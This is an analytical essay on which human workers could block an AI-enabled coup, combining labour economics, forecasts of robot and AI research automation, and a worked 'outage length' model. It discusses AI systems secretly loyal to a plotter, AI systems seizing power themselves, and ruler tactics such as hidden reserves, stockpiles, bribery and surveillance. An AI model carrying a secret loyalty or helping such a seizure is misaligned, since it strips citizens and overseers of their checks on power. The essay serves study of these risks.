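# Which human roles an AI-enabled power seizure would need longest before automation

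## What a seizure of power with AI would still need people to do

An AI-enabled power seizure is the capture of a state by one person or a small group who use AI to do work that earlier usurpers needed other people to do. It is still hypothetical, but it would build on two familiar kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers order troops into key buildings and declare the old government finished. In an executive coup, a leader already in office weakens the courts, the legislature and other checks until nothing restrains him. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup. Both kinds have always needed many helpers, including soldiers to turn up, clerks to process the decrees and workers to keep the electricity on.

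A ruler who needs helpers must pay, persuade or frighten them, and some may still refuse. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that today's autocracies are limited in their repression "by the need to have humans carry out their orders" (quoted by Magee on The Health Care Blog). AI could remove that limit one role at a time. Which roles would be automated last, and which groups could still stop a would-be autocrat, or force terms on him, by refusing to work?

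A group holds a veto if it can stop a seizure of power by refusing to work, and the last veto is the one that survives longest as automation advances. A group's leverage depends less on how hard its work is to automate than on how long a system runs after the group stops work and how long a ruler needs to replace the group. Robots may be unable to clean hotel rooms for decades, but hotel cleaners would still have no veto, because a government can survive without their work.

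### The argument that strikes would stop working

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could end leaders' dependence on other people. Even dictators need military personnel, civil servants and a broad workforce, so some power stays spread through society whatever the constitution says. If AI surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, planning, administration and hacking, and could also control robots good enough to stand in for soldiers and labourers, a leader could replace people with systems loyal to him alone.

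The ruler could replace workers with AI cheaply and in large numbers. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in early 2025, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. It also estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, if the software matched the human brain's computational efficiency. Strikes and civil disobedience after a coup "might be rendered ineffective", according to the paper, because AI could take the strikers' places. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped him into power.

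The paper's conclusion depends heavily on an explicit assumption that AI does physical as well as cognitive work. If that assumption holds in full, the conclusion follows almost by definition, because nobody can hurt an employer by withholding work the employer doesn't need. The open question is what happens before the assumption holds. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company automates its own AI research, then other cognitive work, then physical work, and its chief executive uses the resulting factories and robots to build a drone army. Between the second and third steps, people are still fitting servers into racks and driving lorries.

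Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that AI may speed up research so much that the abilities needed to replace workers all arrive at around the same time, which would leave workers little chance to organise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Hadshar described a slower path. If AI takes over desk work first, manual workers could gain bargaining power for a while before losing it. She hoped that people would use that time to strengthen their institutions, though she was unsure what would happen.

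Hadshar also called labour a form of leverage that nobody can seize. She conceded that a state can lock a worker up, but said that doing so does not get it the work. That claim is too strong, since rulers have extracted a great deal of forced labour. It is more plausible for skilled work, where a frightened technician can work slowly or badly and a guard may not be able to tell.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises much the same worry, but describes a world in which no plotter is necessary because ordinary competition pushes companies and states to replace people. Its account of the security apparatus (the police, the intelligence services and the military) bears most directly on a seizure of power. Even totalitarian states need people to staff this apparatus, which ties a government to its population in two ways. If the government antagonises the apparatus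 too far, or does too much harm to the part of the population its recruits come from, the apparatus might overthrow the government or stand by while others do. Members of the apparatus can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI weakens both ties by supplying autonomous military units and far wider surveillance. A state that can predict unrest may also break it up before it puts pressure on the government. They expect unions to lose leverage because employers would have an alternative to human workers.

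Human enforcers could lose most of their power to block a ruler's orders well before AI replaces the last of them. A ruler can select, pay and watch a few hundred drone operators far more carefully than a conscript army. Amodei has a similar worry about autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports his concern that there could be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

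Oil states partly show what government looks like when it needs fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state living on oil revenue depends less on its citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the military loyal. Hadshar offered rough figures from memory: oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway among them is a healthy democracy. That may be because Norway built its institutions before the oil came, or because it depends on oil less, and three data points are too few to tell which. The comparison is also limited because every oil state still needs soldiers and people to run the wells.

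Replacing a person with an AI system removes that person's veto only if the system obeys. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. They expect pressure to make the systems follow the law, and leaders pushing the other way. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic counts an illegitimate seizure of power by humans using AI, including its own staff, among the most catastrophic outcomes. In another passage, quoted in the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse such help just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Such a rule could matter a good deal against an outsider who only rents the model, but it offers much less protection against someone who controls the training and can remove the rule.

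### The work behind the machines

Large undertakings have needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Whoever runs such a project has to convince those people that it is good, or at least tolerable. A regime that relied on AI would need at least seven kinds of work.

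| Function | What people do in it |
|---|---|
| Chip making | Engineers and technicians run the factories, called fabs, that make the processors AI runs on |
| Data-centre upkeep | Technicians replace failed servers, cables and cooling parts in the buildings that house the processors |
| Electricity supply | Plant operators, grid controllers and line crews generate power and deliver it |
| Robot making and repair | Workers build robots and drones and mend them when they break |
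| Transport and mining | Miners, drivers, sailors and dockers extract raw materials and move parts, fuel and food |
| Frontline enforcement | Soldiers, police and guards, known together as enforcers, apply force or the threat of it to people |
| AI development | Researchers and engineers train, test and update the AI systems |

Each function includes very different jobs. Designing a chip is cognitive work, while clearing a fault in the machine that etches it may need physical work, so AI could take over the two jobs many years apart. A ruler also needs office work in ministries, banks and courts, but so much of it happens on screens that AI could take it over without robots. Farming and medicine support all the other functions for as long as any human workers remain, because workers such as miners and guards need food and medical care.

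Some of these workers also live abroad, where the would-be autocrat's police cannot reach them. For a related reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour spreading the AI chip supply chain over several countries, as one way to share out influence over AI.

### Days, months and years

A would-be autocrat needs different people to seize power in the first days, hold the country for months and keep the machines running for years, so whether a group's refusal matters depends on when it refuses.

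The outcome of the first days depends largely on what people expect to happen. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which treats a military coup as an attempt to make every unit expect the coup to succeed. Few soldiers want to be on the losing side or fire on their compatriots. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, and each hour without a denial makes the claim more credible. Sometimes they gather the top commanders in a room, tell them that everyone has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A minority can beat a hostile majority this way, as long as the members of the majority cannot find out what the others think.

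Davidson applies the same logic to an automated army. If 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough for a coup. Until such systems exist, a plotter at this stage can still be hindered by the refusal of enforcers, their commanders and anyone able to broadcast a convincing denial. Refusal by chip makers would hardly matter, because the processors already installed would keep running through the week even if the fabs stopped.

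Holding the country for months takes many more people than seizing it. Davidson recalls a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. The soldiers succeeded at first but could not govern without cooperation. He tells the story briefly and without a date, and Ghana has had several coups, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it proves it. He adds that sufficiently powerful AI might have changed the outcome by replacing the groups that would not cooperate. A ruler in that position would depend heavily on power stations, ports, data centres and ordinary policing.

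In the years after a coup, the regime would increasingly need new hardware, because processors fail, robots wear out and foreign rivals keep building better ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that coup leaders could hold power indefinitely by leaving AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future, but those systems would need new hardware too. Until AI is self-sufficient, meaning it can maintain and multiply itself with no human work, supplying that hardware will take miners, fab technicians and robot mechanics, most of whom a would-be autocrat could have ignored during the coup itself.

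Soldiers may decide whether a seizure succeeds on the first night, whereas chip-factory engineers may have no influence that night but could affect the chip supply ten years later. Electricity workers could matter at every stage. Much of AI developers' influence comes before the seizure begins. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged that, as of early 2025, giving a prominent AI system a secret loyalty would have taken a lot of technical work, and that colleagues would probably have noticed. Once AI does the research itself, a chief executive could have it do that work with no other human involved.

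How long a ruler could withstand a strike by chip makers also depends on the ruler's ambitions. A ruler content with an ageing stock of machines might hold out for years, but one racing a foreign power would have to offer terms much sooner.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the order

No published study appears to rank these functions by how long they would need people, or by who could stop a seizure of power. Any ranking has to be pieced together from research done for other purposes.

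Theory helps to identify what would give a group a veto, such as scarce skills or a system that fails soon after they leave, but it cannot settle which real workers are in that position. Forecasters estimate when AI could do particular kinds of work, but they are guessing about machines that nobody has built yet. They also don't usually address what would happen if the people now doing that work walked out.

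Controlled tests provide firmer evidence. Researchers give a task to a robot, or to a novice with an AI assistant, and count how often they succeed. But the tasks tend to be short and the surroundings tidy, so success in the laboratory doesn't show how well the same robot or novice would handle an unfamiliar fault on a night shift.

Researchers can observe who works on site at fabs, grids and mines and what they do. But owners set staffing levels based on cost, safety rules and habit, so a headcount can overstate how many people a ruler who didn't care about accidents would need to keep a plant running, even badly. It can also understate the need by leaving out the contractors and suppliers who come when something breaks.

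Only case histories record people refusing under real pressure, with their pay stopped and sometimes with troops at the gate, and how rulers and employers responded. But the replacements in past strikes were mostly other people, such as soldiers, managers or strike-breakers. A group that once won because no one else had its skills might lose to a machine that has them. Where a forecast about a job conflicts with evidence from a working plant, the plant is the better guide to the next few years, but it becomes steadily less reliable after that.

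## Theory: when a job gives its holders a veto

In the nineteenth century, economists began to ask why some small trades could win large pay rises, and their answers help show which groups could hold a veto.

### Marshall's plasterers

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), imagined a strike by plasterers while demand for new houses stayed the same. Builders finish fewer houses and each one sells for a little more, but bricks and carpenters cost no more than before. If no house can do without plaster, builders can offer the plasterers anything up to the price of a house minus the cost of everything else in it. Marshall named four conditions that allow a large rise in pay:

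1. Builders have no good substitute for the plasterers at a moderate price.
2. Buyers will pay much more for a house rather than go without.
3. Plasterers' wages make up only a small part of the cost of a house.
4. Other trades, or the builders themselves, will accept much lower earnings when work is short, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

The third condition is why a small group can do so well. If plasterers' wages were 2% of the cost of a house, a 50% raise would add only 1% to that cost and put off few buyers.

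The economist John Hicks showed in 1932 that this advantage is not general. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, set out his formula, which becomes short if the other inputs are always available at a fixed price:

λ = σ + κ(η − σ)

Here λ is the percentage by which employers cut their use of a group's labour when its wage rises by 1%, so a low λ means a strong bargaining position. The group's share of total costs is κ, while η measures how readily buyers give up the product when its price rises, and σ measures how readily employers can replace the group's labour with something else. Suppose nothing can replace plasterers, so σ is zero. If η is 1 and plasterers account for 2% of total costs, λ is 0.02, and a 50% pay rise reduces their work by only about 1%.

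*The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson, 1988) explains, however, that the advantage of being a small cost disappears when the employer can find substitutes more easily than the buyers can. A ruler who must have electricity at any price is roughly in that position, because his η is close to zero. If his σ is 0.5, a group with 2% of the costs faces a λ of 0.49, and one with 50% of the costs faces a λ of 0.25. The larger group is stronger in this case because replacing a tenth of its workers takes far more machinery than replacing a tenth of the smaller group's.

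So a ruler who will pay anything for the product, and who has even a mediocre substitute for the workers, should worry less about small trades than Marshall's builders did. I would not infer much more than that from the formula. Chirinko and Mallick found that even the rule about substitutes can fail, because a group's share of costs changes as relative prices change. Marshall also warned that such curves have practical value only near the normal state of the market, and a full strike is far from that state because it cuts a group's work to zero.

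Higher pay is also not a veto, since plasterers who win double wages still do the work. But some of Marshall's remarks about the building trade also apply to rulers. He notes that a strike first cuts into employers' earnings, and that employers later pass on much of the loss by dismissing other workers or cutting their wages. Buyers can also settle for less plaster. A ruler could likewise live off reserves, accept power cuts in some districts, and let other workers bear the losses, which might turn them against the strikers.

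### When every task has to work

Marshall's builders could manage with less plaster. In some kinds of work, one failed task ruins everything. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his theory after the sealing rings that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He wrote expected output as

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Each q is the share of its full value that the product keeps, given how well a worker does one task, and n is the number of tasks. k is the amount of capital, α is how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes.

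If output is the product of ten task scores, each 0.99 out of 1, it is about 90% of its maximum. If one worker stops and that task's score falls to zero, output is zero, however well the other nine people work. If the score falls only to 0.5, output drops to about 46% of its maximum.

Kremer assumes that numbers cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. If that were true of power engineers, a ruler could not replace an expert with a crowd of conscripts. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) looks at similar teams from the employer's side. It finds that when tasks depend heavily on one another, one shirking worker can make a project fail, and employers can offer weaker wage incentives because each worker knows how much the result depends on them. That helps the employer only as long as the workers want the project to succeed.

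The O-ring formula cannot show which job would keep its veto longest, though. In a ten-task project, it gives all ten workers the same power to stop everything, and it doesn't account for time. Kremer also describes production in stages, where a late mistake wastes more than an early one, so the best workers do the final steps. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. In staged production, a stoppage at one stage affects the next only after the stock of half-finished goods between them runs out.

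### The last workers left

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds machines to Kremer's theory. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and the employer can give any of them to a machine. The worker then has more time for each remaining task, an effect Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas works through the algebra. The effect can be large, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a worker has time to do ten tasks at a quality of 0.8 each, and output is the product of the ten qualities, or about 0.11. Machines then take over two of the tasks, also at 0.8, and the worker spreads the same hours over the other eight, raising each to 1.0. Output rises to 0.64, so the employer now loses 0.64 rather than 0.11 if the worker walks out. Even if the machines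 did their two tasks at a quality of only 0.33, output would be no lower than before.

The last workers therefore become more valuable as machines take over the work around them, but employers also gain more by replacing them. In Imas's example, an employer that spends $10 million to automate the only human task left in a job saves the whole wage, but one that spends the same sum when people must still do 19 other tasks still needs the worker. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, than about management consultants. A would-be autocrat would have an even stronger incentive than a firm to automate the last task, because doing so would also rid him of someone who could refuse. He might pay far more for that than he would save in wages.

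In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect. The worker may contribute more than ever while the employer's alternative to that worker keeps improving.

The change could also come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that employers may automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve gradually, because automating one task changes the gain from automating the others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also finds that automation happens in jumps, but attributes this to the order of the tasks. If either model is right, a group's leverage could grow for years and then disappear in one round of investment. Both models assume that firms maximize profit, so they are a weaker guide to a ruler who will accept heavy losses to stay in power.

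### Position and organisation

Sociologists have approached the same problem from the workers' side. Erik Olin Wright distinguished structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by forming unions, parties and other organisations. Beverly Silver divided structural power into marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power if their skills are scarce, jobs are plentiful or they can live for a time without wages. They have workplace bargaining power if they work at a point in a tightly connected process where a local stoppage spreads widely. Luca Perrone tried to measure workplace bargaining power in Italian industries, using tables of what industries buy from one another to estimate how far a stoppage in one would disrupt the rest.

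Being hard to automate makes workers scarcer, which helps them in the labour market, but it doesn't mean that a stoppage by them would disrupt other people's work. Like hotel cleaners, the podcasters and personal chefs Borretti describes in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* could keep their jobs longer than most people without ever holding a veto.

Borretti argues that a group has political power if it can fight or do essential work, and can also coordinate. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were scattered and illiterate, so they could not use their leverage. Soviet workers could read and had fairly modern communications, but the state watched and censored every channel. Borretti rejects the simpler explanation, that the state would have killed anyone who resisted, because it implies that no dictatorship would ever have become a democracy. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects AI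 to make surveillance far more effective. Workers could then lose their ability to coordinate, or associational power, years before a machine could do their jobs.

Borretti admits that the argument has an awkward feature. Services make up about 80% of France's economy, but strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyse the country. He infers that office workers share in the leverage of dockers and lorry drivers. If so, democracies could look healthy until machines take over the last essential physical jobs, and no evidence before then could prove the theory wrong.

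### How long the machines would stop

None of these theories includes a clock, and a veto depends on one. The rule below is this reference's own:

**outage length = max(0, min(replacement time, hold-out time) − buffer time)**

Buffer time is how long a system keeps running adequately after a group stops work. Replacement time is how long the ruler needs to restore the group's function with other people or machines. Hold-out time is how long the group can keep refusing to work despite threats, force and lost pay. The outage begins when the buffer runs out and ends when the ruler finds replacements or the group gives in, whichever comes first. If either happens before the buffer runs out, there is no outage.

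The figures in this table are purely illustrative. The control-room crew keeps supply and demand in balance on an electricity grid.

| Group and situation | Buffer time | Replacement time | Hold-out time | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room crew | 6 hours | 30 days | 20 days | 19 days 18 hours |
| Control-room crew, with a trained reserve | 6 hours | 2 days | 20 days | 42 hours |
| Chip engineers, under a ruler content with his existing machines | 3 years | 8 years | 1 year | None |
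| Chip engineers, under a ruler racing a foreign rival | 2 months | 8 years | 1 year | 10 months |

The chip engineers take almost a hundred times as long to replace as the control-room operators. Yet in the third row their strike achieves nothing, because they run out of money two years before the ruler runs out of working chips. Machines would replace the engineers later than the operators, but the operators would have the stronger veto.

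The fourth row changes only what the ruler counts as adequate, and he now feels the strike after two months. Even then, ten months without new chips may harm him less than three weeks without a controlled grid. The rule measures only how long an outage lasts, so someone still has to judge whether the ruler could survive it. A ruler who thinks he could not may offer terms before the strike begins.

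An outage lasts until the operators are replaced or give in, whichever comes first, so automation can progress for a long time without weakening their veto. Since the operators would give in on day 20, cutting their replacement time from 30 days to 21 changes nothing, but cutting it from 20 days to two removes most of the outage. Similarly, extra savings in a strike fund are useless once the replacements have arrived.

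A ruler can shorten replacement time with new machines or with AI-directed labour, in which novices follow an AI's step-by-step instructions. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss AI-directed labour in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. A ruler can also lengthen the buffer by secretly training a reserve or building up stocks before he moves. Figures from normal times will therefore tend to overstate the outage that a well-prepared ruler would face.

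### Force, money and divided loyalties

Threats, arrests and stopped pay all shorten hold-out time, and a group too frightened to begin a strike has a hold-out time of zero. But if the ruler kills the operators or drives them abroad, they can no longer give in, and he has to wait for replacements. In the first row of the table, the outage would grow from just under 20 days to just under 30. Threatening workers who are hard to replace is therefore more useful to him than harming them, unless he can make an example of a few and keep the rest.

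The rule also treats people as either working or absent, but coerced people often keep working and do the job less well. Suppose that nine workers in Kremer's ten-task project still perform at 0.99 but the tenth, under guard, performs at 0.7. Output falls to about 64% of its maximum. A ruler might find that adequate for a power station but far too low for a chip factory.

Bribery can also shorten hold-out time. By Marshall's reasoning, a ruler could offer an indispensable group an enormous bribe, up to what the state is worth to him less what everyone else costs. If the operators want more money, he can buy their cooperation, though the terms they extract protect nobody else. Bribery fails if they want him gone, because he won't agree to leave. Promises of lifelong privileges also become less credible as automation advances, because workers who expect a machine to replace them next year would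 want the money now. And if several groups are each indispensable, each can demand most of what the ruler stands to gain, and he cannot pay them all.

Divisions within a group matter more than its average commitment. If a grid has 100 operators and can run adequately with 20, a strike fails once the 20 least committed return to work. If the grid needs 90, 11 determined operators can keep it from running properly. A group's hold-out time is therefore the time until enough members return, which may be much shorter than its leaders could last. The number needed may fall in an emergency, when the ruler stops caring about safety rules and reasonable hours.

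The rule covers one group at a time, so it leaves out the effect of several groups refusing together. Soldiers who are running a power station cannot also patrol the streets. If the same few thousand loyal people are the reserve for every essential service, a second strike makes the first group of strikers take longer to replace.

The rule fits foreign suppliers less well. The ruler's police cannot reach them, so if they have other customers they can keep refusing for years, though he can still stockpile parts or look for another source. However, a company or government usually makes the decision to refuse. The technicians who make a part may not know where it is going, and their government may stop the exports without asking them or may want the trade to continue. The veto can therefore belong to a foreign state rather than to its workers, and the state may give it up in exchange for something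 it wants more.

### Whether small groups are stronger

As machines take over jobs, the groups of workers that remain will mostly shrink. Five people can agree on a plan in one conversation, and each can tell whether the others are keeping to it, which Borretti's peasants could not do. The remaining workers may also be better paid if the focus mechanism raises their wages, and people with savings can hold out longer.

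The group's small size also helps the ruler. Paying 200 operators $1 million each costs $200 million, while paying 200,000 soldiers the same amount costs $200 billion. As with the drone operators, he can also choose such a small group carefully, watch them closely, and threaten their families.

Suppose the ruler needs only one member of a group to stay, and each member independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is 59% in a group of five and about one in 38,000 in a group of 100. Now suppose he needs every member, and each independently has only a 5% chance of refusing. The chance of at least one refusal is 23% in a group of five and more than 99% in a group of 100. A smaller group is therefore more likely to block the ruler if he needs only one member, but less likely to if he needs them all.

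In practice, people watch one another when deciding whether to obey, as soldiers do in a coup, so both mass refusal and mass obedience are more likely than these sums suggest. Easy coordination also helps most when the crisis is a surprise. Given years to prepare, a ruler can fill a small control room with relatives and party members, but he would struggle to staff an entire railway that way. I think shrinking numbers will therefore weaken most groups against a patient ruler, except those whose skills are so rare that he has to employ even people who despise him.

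## Forecasts: which human work experts expect to last longest

A ruler gains from waiting only if machines eventually replace the people he still has to employ. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who debated AI self-sufficiency in the magazine Asterisk, differ by about forty years on when that could happen. Cotra works for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra would call AI systems self-sufficient if, after a plague had killed every human, they could keep their power stations running and repair whatever broke. They would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch new chips.

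Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI could pass this test within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

### Why they are forty years apart

Lee argues from machines that already work. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't name a breakthrough they lacked. He suspects that the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to look after them, and that margins were thin. He draws a similar lesson from Waymo's driverless cars. Ten years ago the software handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very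 hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

He thinks humanoid robots will take longer. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, durable copies. Durability matters because nobody would buy a robot that had to go back to the factory every week for repairs.

Cotra thinks software limits today's robots more than hardware does, whereas Lee thinks the hardware, especially the hands, also falls well short of the human body. If Cotra is right, better AI would make existing robots useful straight away. She expects companies to automate research and physical work in parallel, and she expects physical skills to come from very broad training, much as coding, conversation and essay writing did, rather than from building one machine for each task. AI might even skip robots by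 inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule that out but thinks it could take decades.

They disagree partly about how many robots are needed. Cotra takes roughly 10,000 humanoid robots a year as current output and asks whether one should extrapolate if output of good robots doubled every year. At that pace, factories would have built about ten million robots after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. A ten-year forecast therefore works if a few million robots are enough, as Cotra assumes, but not if Lee's 100 million are needed. Better software can't remove this manufacturing delay, because robots are physical objects, as Denain and Rivière point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026).

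Lee also expects most robots to stay specialised. An arm bolted to a factory floor can do most of a task cheaply if a person brings it the parts, and a self-driving lorry needs somebody to unload it. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest, and then expand the operation. If he is right, people could remain essential for a long time while doing little of the work.

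### From tens of millions of people to a thousand

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees, but neither derives the number. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it needs over time.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of human workers needed could fall. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might one day need only thousands of people, who would do odd jobs. Lee doesn't believe it, because the places where people are needed are far apart. A robot might do 99% of the work of replacing a cable on a telephone pole or in a crawl space, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%. If a product needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He isn't sure whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions of people.

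That objection is weaker for a would-be autocrat than for Cotra's plague scenario. AI systems that outlive humanity have to replace every input permanently, but an autocrat who can buy copper abroad, or who has five years of spare parts in a warehouse, does not yet need loyal workers at the Chilean mine.

Cotra says the number of people still needed matters a great deal for judging the threat. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She has in mind AI systems that seize power for themselves, but the same reasoning applies to a human usurper. Suppose he needs one guard for every ten workers. A million workers would require 100,000 guards, who could also refuse, while a thousand workers would require only 100. He might not need guards at all for a thousand workers, since many political movements could supply that many volunteers.

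Whether workers hold a veto depends on how hard they are to replace as well as how many are needed. In one of Cotra's examples, an AI uses earpieces to direct a thousand people doing unskilled work. A ruler could replace any of them within days, but replacing a thousand engineers would be much harder if only they knew how to adjust certain machines. Cotra treats the number of people and the expertise they need as separate questions.

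Lee concedes that if the whole system needed only a thousand bodies, AI could get by with robots that broke down once a week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. High costs may protect millions of jobs from automation for decades, but a ruler with a national budget could afford to automate the last thousand.

### Six milestones

A would-be autocrat could seize power before AI is self-sufficient. Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She also expects an ambiguous period in which people do a few scattered tasks and nobody is sure how irreplaceable those people are.

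Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, divides automation into stages. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all without people. No major sector has clearly done so. If everyone stopped farming, the tractors would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. A sector reaches parity when losing the machines would hurt it more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows the computer down.

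Workers can keep their leverage after a sector passes parity. Suppose a sector would lose 80% of its output without its people and 90% without its machines. It has passed parity, but a strike would still stop most of its output. The ruler could probably tolerate that for a while in AI research, but not in electricity. Workers lose their veto somewhere between adequacy and supremacy, once the ruler can bear the loss of output.

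Cotra notes that adequacy will be hard to spot, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just manage it. If workers went on strike against a ruler, both sides might have to guess whether his machines could do the work alone.

Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, by which she means chips, fabs, fab equipment, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. In April 2026 she thought research was very close to adequacy and might have reached it, though her best guess was that progress would stop within weeks if the people left. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

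At the end of the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra explains why production would be automated after research. Automated research would probably yield AI that learns new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. Completing the three production stages would then depend mainly on installing the AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control, and Lee expects both to be slow.

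*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post on AI software engineering (SWE) by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Cotra's median forecasts for parity as early 2030 in research and mid 2032 in production. Redwood's own median for research parity is early 2031. It gives late 2034 for a broader version of production parity that also covers winning wars, including strategy, tactics and logistics. The gap between the two milestones is almost four years in Redwood's forecasts and a little over two in Cotra's. Including war may explain some of the difference, but Redwood doesn't estimate its effect separately.

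Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's tends to exaggerate the time between them. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances accumulate, which pushes the later median further out. Redwood's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at essentially all remote work, for example, are about 3.5 years apart, but its median estimate of the time between them is about 1.75 years. If the same is true of Cotra's estimates, she expects miners, fab technicians and power workers to outlast AI researchers by perhaps a year or two. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a similarly short gap.

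### AI researchers as the first to go

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers AI researchers, provides the best current evidence about any of these groups. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

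The central estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR may have a stronger case than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra (2026), who took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and test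 compute matter equally, and test compute stays the same, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour, because the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times the labour, which she then raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

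Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to give them more compute. If labour and test compute both triple, research can go three times as fast without a ninefold rise in labour. He puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, progress depends more on chips than METR's estimate implies, and some leverage shifts from researchers to the people who make and run the hardware.

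A company may still need its researchers even if AI speeds up its work tenfold. In early 2026 Redwood Research set AI agents to work on large software projects with an hour or two of written guidance, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, they did only a few days' to a little over a week's worth, mostly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Later models may have narrowed that gap. Where it remains, the focus mechanism that Gans and Goldfarb describe makes the researchers who decide what to try next more valuable as AI takes over the rest of the work.

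The ruler might need very few AI researchers, though. If the tenfold figure is right, a tenth of the staff could do roughly as much work as the whole staff once did, so he would have to keep only that tenth on his side. Researchers would also struggle to hurt him quickly by leaving, since the models they had already trained would keep running.

METR's findings led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive during 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would choose its AI researchers with no human ones over the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher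 in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that his median for full automation is 2040.
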